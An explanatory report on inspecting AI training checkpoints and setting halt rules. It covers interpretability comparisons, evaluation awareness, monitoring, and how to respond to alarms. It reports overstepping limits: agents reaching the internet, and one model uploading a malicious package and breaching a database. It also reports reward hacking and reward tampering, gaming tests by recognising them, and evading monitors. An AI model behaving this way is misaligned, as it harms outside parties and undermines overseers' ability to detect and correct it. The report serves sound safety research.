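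To check the measure, the researchers removed each task's ten most important features one at a time and observed which checkpoint this harmed more. The rank correlation with the relative indirect effect averaged about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo for the relative decoder norm. Measuring features' effects on a behaviour is therefore a better way to find which ones drive it than comparing their decoder norms.

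Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but its features kept changing. Many of the most important features belonged mainly to the 4-billion-token checkpoint or mainly to the final one. Early features tended to detect fragments of words, such as "-ans", while later ones detected broader classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion.

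A developer therefore cannot infer from flat test scores that a model has stopped changing internally. But the changes in this study were harmless refinements of grammar, and most changes in a frontier run will probably be harmless too. Developers cannot stop training over every internal change, because no run would finish.

The crosscoder's reconstructions were also least accurate for the most trained checkpoint. Replacing Pythia's activations with reconstructed ones raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The increase was smaller for the less trained models partly because their loss was already high. This is still a problem for an inspector, who most needs an accurate description of the newest checkpoint.

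A crosscoder may also show differences that come from its own training rather than from the models, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks store more features than they have neurons. To guard against this, researchers can train the crosscoder from several random starting points (Bayazit and colleagues used three) and confirm any important difference by experimenting on the checkpoints themselves.

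### Why a tool can fail on another checkpoint

A probe or SAE reads particular directions in a model's activity, and further training can change what those directions represent. Checkpoints from the same run all have the same number of neurons, so an outdated tool still runs and produces plausible readings.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reported a clear failure of this kind. The paper studied the readout, the table of weights that turns a model's final internal activity into a score for each possible next token. An SAE fitted to the readout of Pythia-160M's final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. A dictionary fitted to 32 checkpoints together worked on both early and late ones. It was nearly as accurate as separate SAEs for each checkpoint and used only 2–4% of its features for each token, compared with 11–14% for the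 separate SAEs. The experiment used output weights from a small model, so an SAE trained on activations in the middle of a frontier model may work across checkpoints better or worse than this one did.

The study also found that early behavioural tests can understate what a model has learned. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's 143,000 training steps, a probe could almost always identify from the model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's choice of verb was still no better than chance, because its readout did not yet use that information. The readout in the Pythia models reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, and the gap between probe results and behaviour later closed on several tasks. The gap therefore matters mainly for very early inspections, and nobody has shown that dangerous abilities follow the same pattern.

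Combining parts of different checkpoints can also mislead. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's final readout to its internal activity at step 1,000, accuracy on verbs rose from 80% to 92.5%. When they rotated the final readout to align with the one from step 1,000, accuracy fell to 57%. How well the later readout seemed to work on the earlier checkpoint depended on how the researchers matched their coordinates.

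Safety-related directions also change during training. In exploratory experiments on 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones changed gradually within each training stage and more sharply between stages. The largest change came when pretraining ended and fine-tuning began. Directions from the earliest checkpoints could not reliably control whether the finished model refused a request. Those from late pretraining had a modest effect, and those from post-training worked much better.

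In the same experiments, a probe for harmful prompts scored very highly even on a model with random weights, which cannot have learned what harm is. The harmful and harmless prompts used different words, so the probe could separate them by vocabulary alone. When the harmless prompts closely matched the harmful ones in wording and structure, the score on the random model fell to near chance. A developer can run the same check with little compute by testing every probe on the checkpoint from step zero.

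Before comparing versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on others. This is good evidence that the SAE still described most of the model's activity, but not that it had features for rare new concepts.

A feature's role can change even when the SAE still detects it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the effects of individual features can change during post-training. Anthropic ran its SAE analyses on various early versions of that model, so the behaviour they illustrate may not represent the final one. Researchers should therefore repeat the behavioural experiment as well as the measurement at each inspection. For example, if suppressing a feature made the last checkpoint more honest,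 they should test whether it still does.

### A persona feature and emergent misalignment

The best-known safety result from this kind of comparison comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

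The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the pretrained version of GPT-4o and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They used 44 prompts, including one that asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and selected 1,000 candidates.

To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. The researchers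 named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concern sarcasm.

These features suggest how narrow training could have such broad effects. GPT-4o probably learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other traits.

The toxic persona feature sometimes changed when a behavioural test detected no misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad data, the feature was much more active, although the models scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The feature was therefore more sensitive than the test to small amounts of bad data. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature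 would have given an earlier warning within one training run.

The feature was also more active in a model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, even though it also scored 0% on the main test. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. The feature therefore revealed a problem that the main test missed, though a broader set of behavioural tests could also find it.

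Low activation of the toxic persona feature does not rule out misalignment. Some models that the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data became partly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers, even though the feature was barely active in them. The researchers think this misalignment has a different cause.

They also had several advantages that a frontier developer may lack. They knew which behaviour they were looking for, a grader could recognise it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for one SAE to describe the model before and after. To test whether they could have found the relevant features without knowing the behaviour, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data and not the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone reading the descriptions of those 100 might have noticed the problem.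 But the researchers did not know how well they could test a feature's effects without a known behaviour to measure.

Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar three-stage search that separates features that cause misalignment from those that only accompany it. The search has to be efficient because even the smallest SAE in that paper has more than 60,000 features.

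For evidence from successive checkpoints of the same run, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and examined them every ten steps. Before training, they found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). At checkpoint k, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations and measured how far the average had moved along each trait's direction:

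Δs_t = (h_k − h_0) · d_t

Here h_k is the average at checkpoint k, h_0 the average before training, and d_t the direction for trait t. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured share exceeded 6%.

They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs with three datasets it had not seen. It missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 others (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm by the checkpoint where the model's behaviour crossed the 6% line, and in the other four it was late. Those 20 include runs where both happened at the same checkpoint, so the result does not show how often developers would have had time to act.

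Harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model a long way. Two Llama models shifted by the same amount along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Nghiem and colleagues had to use all seven traits to tell them apart. Most of their experiments trained only a small adapter. When they trained all the weights, the shift reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that a change in the training method may require recalibration, and a long RL run would be a much bigger change than any they tried.

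When a problem is easy to provoke, developers can find the last good checkpoint with behavioural tests alone. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps during 40-step fine-tuning runs and gave each one ordinary behavioural tests. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the intended task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Internal comparison is more valuable if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

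### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had reason to suspect this of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As post-training progressed, the model said more and more often that it was being tested. In a set of 100 scenarios that tempted it to act badly, the final version said so more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action.

The comparison of features supported the suspicion. Features that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten that had increased most on at least one set of misalignment tests. Features barely changed on pretraining documents, and the changes on random chat questions mostly concerned the conversation's format. Two features for harmful AI characters and misaligned AIs had become less active, which suggests that part of the improvement in behaviour was real.

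Anthropic then suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness. It used features from the comparison, six other SAE features, and directions from pairs of sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real. Suppressing any of them made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features to the same degree produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model probably didn't cause the misbehavior on its own.

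The earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without suppression, so awareness of being tested seems to explain some of the newer model's better behaviour, but not all of it. In research sabotage scenarios, suppression raised the newer model's rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In financial crime scenarios, the newer model's rate stayed at zero.

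Anthropic repeated the experiment on the early checkpoint, where suppression caused much more misbehaviour than in the final model, and in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4 showed. Post-training had therefore probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Researchers could not have separated this improvement from the effect of test recognition by inspecting only the finished model.

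Other explanations are possible. A direction labelled as evaluation awareness might also carry information about ethics, and steering might weaken the model's reasoning. In unmodified responses from the early checkpoint, the features only weakly predicted which ones would be misaligned. The comparison showed no growth in features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic described these experiments as far from airtight.

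Anthropic also compared checkpoints without using features, by amplifying the difference between their outputs. The method calculates a new score for each possible next token:

amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

If a token scores 2 at the earlier checkpoint and 3 at the later one, its amplified score with α = 1 is 4. Amplification exaggerates the changes made by training, so rare behaviour appears more often and researchers need fewer samples to find it. In these tests, it made the model mention testing more frequently and often sooner. The method shows how behaviour has changed, but not which internal mechanism is responsible.

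Evaluation awareness is still an issue in 2026. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to say it is being tested, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but a falling rate of misbehaviour across checkpoints is ambiguous evidence for a training gate until researchers suppress evaluation awareness at each one and retest the model.

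### What an inspection costs

Published work gives costs for parts of an inspection, mostly on small models.

| Work | Model | Reported scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder for two checkpoints (Bayazit and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 6 hours on one A100 chip |
| Crosscoder for three checkpoints (Bayazit and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 12 hours on one A100 chip |
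| Dictionary of readout weights for 32 checkpoints (He and colleagues) | About 7 billion parameters | 16–32 chip-hours |
| Seven-trait monitor (Nghiem and colleagues) | 7–9 billion parameters | 115 prompts per checkpoint, after calibration on 48 training runs |
| SAE for finding persona features (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 2.1 million features, trained on 136 billion tokens |

The SAE for GPT-4o had 128 times as many features as the 1-billion-parameter crosscoders and used 340 times as much text, so costs from small models say little about a frontier inspection. A rough calculation is more useful. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. Suppose a developer wants a crosscoder for two checkpoints of a model that uses a trillion parameters on each token. Collecting activations from 400 million tokens would take

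2 × 10¹² × 4 × 10⁸ × 2 = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations,

where the last 2 stands for the two checkpoints. That is less than 0.002% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With 136 billion tokens, the total is 5.4 × 10²³, or about 0.5% of the run. If the run takes 100 days, the same computers could collect those activations in about 13 hours. Training the crosscoder would add to this, and ten such inspections would use at least 5% as much computation as the run itself. A developer could save most of that by reusing one SAE, as Anthropic did, as long as it checks each time that the SAE still works.

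Beyond the computation, someone has to interpret and test the features. If researchers steer a model with each of 1,000 candidate features and collect one answer to each of 44 prompts, they have 44,000 answers to grade. Other AI models can do much of this work. OpenAI used one to grade answers, and Anthropic used one to label most of its features, though people labelled the ones that mattered most. Once calibrated, the seven-trait monitor takes far less computation and work, and Nghiem and colleagues intend it to trigger more intensive behavioural tests. A developer could run a similar monitor on every saved checkpoint and keep crosscoders and steering experiments for scheduled inspections and for checkpoints where the monitor detects an unusual change.

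## Setting the rule for halting

A halt rule is a condition, set before a run starts, under which training must stop. Without one, the people in charge have to decide what a worrying inspection result means after seeing it, when stopping could lose them weeks of computing time.

### The parts of a usable rule

A usable halting rule states what the inspectors measure, what result stops the run, who decides and how quickly, and what happens if the result is unclear. "Training will stop if the model shows serious signs of deception" is too vague, because two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether it applied. An invented rule for an RL run might read as follows:

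| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The share of 300 fixed scenarios in which the checkpoint takes a misaligned action while researchers suppress its awareness of being tested |
| Threshold | Training continues only if the results show, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1% |
| Decision-maker | A safety team that does not report to the head of the run |
| Deadline | RL pauses when the inspection begins, and the team decides within three days |
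| Unclear result | RL stays paused while the team repeats the test with new scenarios; a second unclear result counts as a failure |

A threshold for halting can fail if evaluators cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If METR could not settle the question even with the extensive non-public data it had seen, a halt rule based on that threshold would have led to a dispute over whether the models had crossed it instead of stopping the run.

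It matters who decides whether to halt a run, because someone can always find a reason to dismiss an alarm. Anthropic automatically checks its RL environments, the combinations of tasks, tools and graders in which a model trains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

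A halting rule needs a deadline for deciding whether to halt, as well as one for raising the alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

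### False alarms and missed cases

Any threshold produces some false alarms, and they accumulate over a run. If a test wrongly flags a sound checkpoint 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent checks is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

To bring this down to 5%, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. A stricter threshold would achieve that but miss more problematic checkpoints. The developer could instead use the 1% test only to trigger a closer examination. Suppose the closer examination clears 90% of the sound checkpoints that the test flagged and confirms 90% of the problematic ones. The chance of a false halt over 50 checks falls to 4.9%, while a detection rate of 90% falls to 81%.

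The developer could instead stop the run if either of two tests raises an alarm. If an internal probe detects 60% of problematic checkpoints, a behavioural test detects 50%, and their errors are independent, together they detect 80%. If each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is almost 10%. Requiring both tests to agree would reduce detection to 30% and lose the main advantage of looking inside the model, which is that it can reveal problems behavioural tests miss. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was more active in some models that scored 0% on the main behavioural test.

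The detection rate mostly determines how much a pass should reassure anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are problematic and a test has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detection rate | Problematic models that pass | Sound models that pass | Share of passing models that are problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being problematic. Passing the weaker test only cuts that to 5.5%.

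Staff can use the same numbers to judge how seriously to take an alarm. With a detection rate of 90%, the test flags 90 problematic models and 45 sound ones, so two alarms in three are real. But if only 1% of models are problematic, the test flags nine problematic models and about 50 sound ones. Staff would then see more than five false alarms for every real one and could easily get into the habit of dismissing alarms.

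Behavioural tests often produce no failures at all, which is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that failed on average once in every 150 tasks would pass all 300 trials about 13% of the time, and over a million tasks it would fail more than 6,000 times. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

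The trials must also be independent and resemble the situations that matter. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the developer effectively has 30 trials and the bound rises to 9.5%. If the model recognises the scenarios as tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests, however many trials there are.

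### Stopping on danger or continuing on safety

Suppose a developer can accept a failure rate of at most 1%. It could stop the run when the evidence shows that the rate is above 1%, or let the run continue only when the evidence shows that the rate is below 1%. The two rules differ only when the evidence is too weak to show whether the rate is above or below 1%. Each bound in the table has 95% confidence.

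| Failures | Lower and upper bounds on the failure rate | Stop on evidence of danger | Continue only on evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 trials | 0% and 26% | Continue | Stop |
| 2 in 300 trials | 0.1% and 2.1% | Continue | Stop |
| 0 in 300 trials | 0% and 1.0% | Continue | Continue |
| 10 in 300 trials | 1.8% and 5.6% | Stop | Stop |

If a run stops only on evidence of danger, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop it, such as a safety team or a regulator. A developer can then carry on after very little testing, because ten trials will rarely prove that a model is dangerous. Requiring evidence of safety before a run continues shifts the burden to the developer and gives it a reason to test thoroughly. Suppose the developer must show that the failure rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without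 a failure. With 1,000 trials, the developer can allow up to four failures and still show that the rate is below 1%, and the same model passes more than 99% of the time.

The choice between the rules depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a model is problematic, H the cost of halting a sound run, and D the cost of continuing with a problematic model. Halting is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

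p > H / (H + D).

If D is 20 times H, the developer should halt when p is above 4.8%. In the earlier example, only a pass on the stronger test would justify continuing. If D is 99 times H, the limit is 1%, and the run should stop even after the model passes the stronger test, because a 1.2% risk remains. Nobody can measure D for a catastrophe, so the developer has to choose a value. A company would bear most of H itself, while the public would bear much of D, so a company choosing alone is likely to set the limit too high.

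In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some work because it lacked evidence of safety. Its Preparedness Framework counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary tests did not establish that Astra could do this, but the company could not rule it out. It therefore paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and announced the decision the day after reaching that conclusion.

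Ruling out an ability is much easier than ruling out a hidden goal. If a model makes no progress on a hard hacking task after experts have tried to bring out its full ability, it probably can't do the task. But a model may behave well either because it has good intentions or because it is hiding bad ones. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Strictly requiring evidence of safety could therefore stop every frontier run until the science improves.

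Anthropic has taken on the burden of proof in its reports on finished models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of its deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds a longer argument from separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One supporting claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, but the report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine that claim for a new run.

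### Monitoring rules in operation

OpenAI has published the most detailed halt rule of any frontier developer. The rule is part of the monitoring of tool-using RL runs and evaluations that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. When activation classifiers flag something, automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to either conclusively dismiss the alert or pause the activity.

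Under the rule, a run may proceed without anyone showing that the model is safe, and only a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the most serious kind of alert. After that alert, the burden of proof shifts to staff, who must prove that nothing is wrong. This is sensible for a system that watches a run continuously, since few runs would proceed if staff had to justify each step in advance. OpenAI's statement does not specify how likely a violation must be to trigger the alert, or what counts as conclusive proof.

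Checking in stages also keeps false alarms manageable. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in a million, it would raise 1,000 false alarms for every billion tokens, far too many for people to investigate. The full system's 20% compute overhead is small compared with the losses from pausing runs for false alarms.

OpenAI had monitored frontier RL runs before the break-in, but not every training run or use of a model that involved tools. Once it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. A halt rule works only for activity that someone is monitoring, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer may not know beforehand which activity is dangerous.

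This system catches harmful actions as they happen but does not judge a checkpoint's goals, so a model that has learned to behave until it has a better opportunity could finish the run without triggering an alert. Deciding whether a checkpoint is fit for further training requires a separate rule with its own threshold.

Anthropic has described similar monitoring in less detail. After its models broke into outside systems, it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a classifier for them. The version it uses in its own evaluations blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the RL version so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

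Anthropic mostly halts individual environments rather than whole runs. It began building tools to detect bad habits learned in RL after finding, only late in training, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than those tools could check them, and it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

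Removing one faulty environment disrupts training much less than stopping a run, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence. But if the model has already learned to cheat there, the habit may persist in the weights after the environment is removed, so the developer also has to examine the checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview by three days after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether it had set a threshold for this beforehand.

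### What real checks have missed

The detection rates in the examples above are invented, and nobody knows the true rate for misalignment that arises in ordinary training. To measure it, developers would need a sample of models known to be misaligned, and misaligned models that passed every test are the most likely to be missing from that sample. Incidents provide some evidence about the rate because they reveal problems that earlier checks missed.

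In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database.

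Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The audits had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. More trials of the existing scenarios might never have revealed this behaviour, even though it was common in the right circumstances. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of trials.

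A halt rule based on change between checkpoints might not have helped either. Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on with its task. Anthropic found examples of this biased reasoning in transcripts from RL runs, but it did not become more frequent as training continued. Interpretability gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state, even though researchers knew which transcript to examine and what to look for.

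Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Separate monitors that read the model's chain of thought afterwards caught two of the three incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Two out of three is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 14% to 98%, so the test shows a weakness but doesn't give a useful estimate of the rate.

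Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but this set left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar severity. Across 9.2 million transcripts, even a reviewer with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 13 false alarms for each of the seven runs.

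METR, an outside reviewer, has also questioned whether Anthropic's methods are sensitive enough. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement concerned the alignment assessment. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and METR pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also drew some confidence from the weeks the model had already spent in public use, evidence that a developer cannot have when deciding whether to continue a training run.

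Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so stronger evidence may exist elsewhere in the company. Limited capability is a poor reason to continue a training run, because the run is meant to increase capability.

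### Company commitments to halt

Most halt commitments that companies have published concern dangerous abilities rather than hidden goals. In March 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in seven of 12 company safety policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. OpenAI's policy at the time barred further development if a model's risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

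These commitments leave a company plenty of room for judgement, since it usually runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and assesses its own safeguards. They can still affect what it does. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, it slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

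Anthropic removed its own commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the new version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's criticisms and summarises Amodei's answer that the company needed the flexibility. In the same reply, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy of pushing other companies to build AI responsibly by showing that it can be done. He believes this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier, and a long halt by Anthropic alone would make it hard to stay there.

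There is a reasonable case for flexibility. Tests go out of date, and a rule written two years earlier might stop a harmless run while permitting a dangerous one. If one company halts and its rivals do not, the halt may not reduce total risk much. But a commitment is most useful when a company would rather not stop, which is also when it will find flexibility most attractive. Anthropic remained willing to stop after dropping the promise, and has since paused RL environments and delayed a pretraining run without being bound to do either. Dropping the promise still left outsiders with less basis for predicting when the company would stop, or for objecting if it carried on.

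A company could keep much of the flexibility by committing to a default instead of an absolute ban. Training would stop whenever a result crossed the threshold. The company could override the halt only through a written decision, signed by a named executive and given to an outside reviewer within a few days, so it could not quietly ignore a good rule. It could also correct a bad rule by revising the tests between runs, but not during one.

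## Responding to an alarm and restarting the run

Halting a run prevents the model from learning anything worse but leaves its weights unchanged. Before training continues, the developer has to decide what to do with the checkpoint that triggered the alarm and with the tasks or data that may have caused the problem.

### Four possible responses

The developer can continue under closer watch, remove the training tasks at fault, roll back to an earlier checkpoint, or start again from scratch.

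Continuing the run under closer monitoring makes sense if the alarm may have been false. It takes little extra effort and produces more evidence, since a chance result should disappear at the next checkpoint while a real trend should continue. If the problem is real, however, training keeps rewarding the model for it, and during RL the model also has tools. The developer should therefore set the date of the next inspection in advance and restrict the tools until then.

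Removing tasks addresses a common cause of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to such behaviour, especially those in which a model can cheat or cannot succeed without cheating. To measure the effect, it trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its test environment, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. It behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

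The experiment is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause serious misalignment. It does not show that a model unlearns the habit once the tasks are removed, because Anthropic only tested adding them.

A rollback discards everything the model learned after the chosen checkpoint, including problems that no test has detected. When Anthropic rolled back Claude Mythos Preview by three days in February 2026, the model was not only writing notes to an imaginary reviewer but also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments before resuming, since the model would otherwise have learned the same habits again. The chosen checkpoint must also be free of the problem, which may exist for some time before a test can detect it, so it is prudent to go back a little further than the last checkpoint that passed.

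Starting from scratch can mean repeating all of post-training from the pretrained model, or repeating pretraining as well. It is the most expensive response, but it makes sense when the developer cannot tell when the problem began, or when the problem casts doubt on the whole recipe. It also lets the developer use better alignment methods from the beginning. Running the same recipe again would probably lead to the same problem.

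The cheaper responses carry a risk that is easy to overlook. Suppose an RL run is 40 days old when a test finds a problem that was absent on day 24. Rolling back to day 24 costs 16 days of training. If the developer removes the faulty tasks and carries on, there might be a 50% chance that the problem persists and an 80% chance that an inspection on day 46 finds it. The developer would then have to roll back 22 days, so the expected loss is

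0.5 × 0.8 × 22 = 8.8 days.

Carrying on therefore saves about a week on average, but there is a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that the problem persists and the inspection misses it. If a rolled-back run with repaired tasks has only a 10% chance of developing the problem again, that risk falls to 2% (0.1 × 0.2).

Each response requires different evidence before training resumes:

| Response | Evidence that would justify continuing |
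|---|---|
| Continue under closer watch | Repeated tests with new scenarios do not reproduce the result, or staff find the fault in the test that caused it |
| Remove tasks | An experiment shows that the tasks caused the problem, and the current checkpoint passes tests that played no part in finding it |
| Roll back | The earlier checkpoint passes a test with a known detection rate, and a short trial with repaired tasks does not bring the problem back |
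| Start again | The developer can explain why the old recipe failed, and small runs with the new recipe support the explanation |

### Searching between two checkpoints

Before repairing any tasks, the developer has to find the ones that caused the problem. Two neighbouring checkpoints from one run differ only because of the training between them, so if the later one has the problem and the earlier one does not, it makes sense to search the data from that interval first.

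Repeatedly halving the gap between saved checkpoints might narrow the onset to an interval of 125 steps. If the model makes 500 attempts at tasks in each step, that interval contains 62,500 attempts to search, about 0.6% of the 10 million in a run of 20,000 steps.

Researchers can narrow the search further by comparing the model's success on each task before and after the interval. A task is suspicious if the model was stuck on it and then suddenly did well. Researchers may discover from reading the model's attempts that it had found a way to make a program's tests pass without solving the problem. They can then check every other task for the same weakness and build a classifier to recognise the trick.

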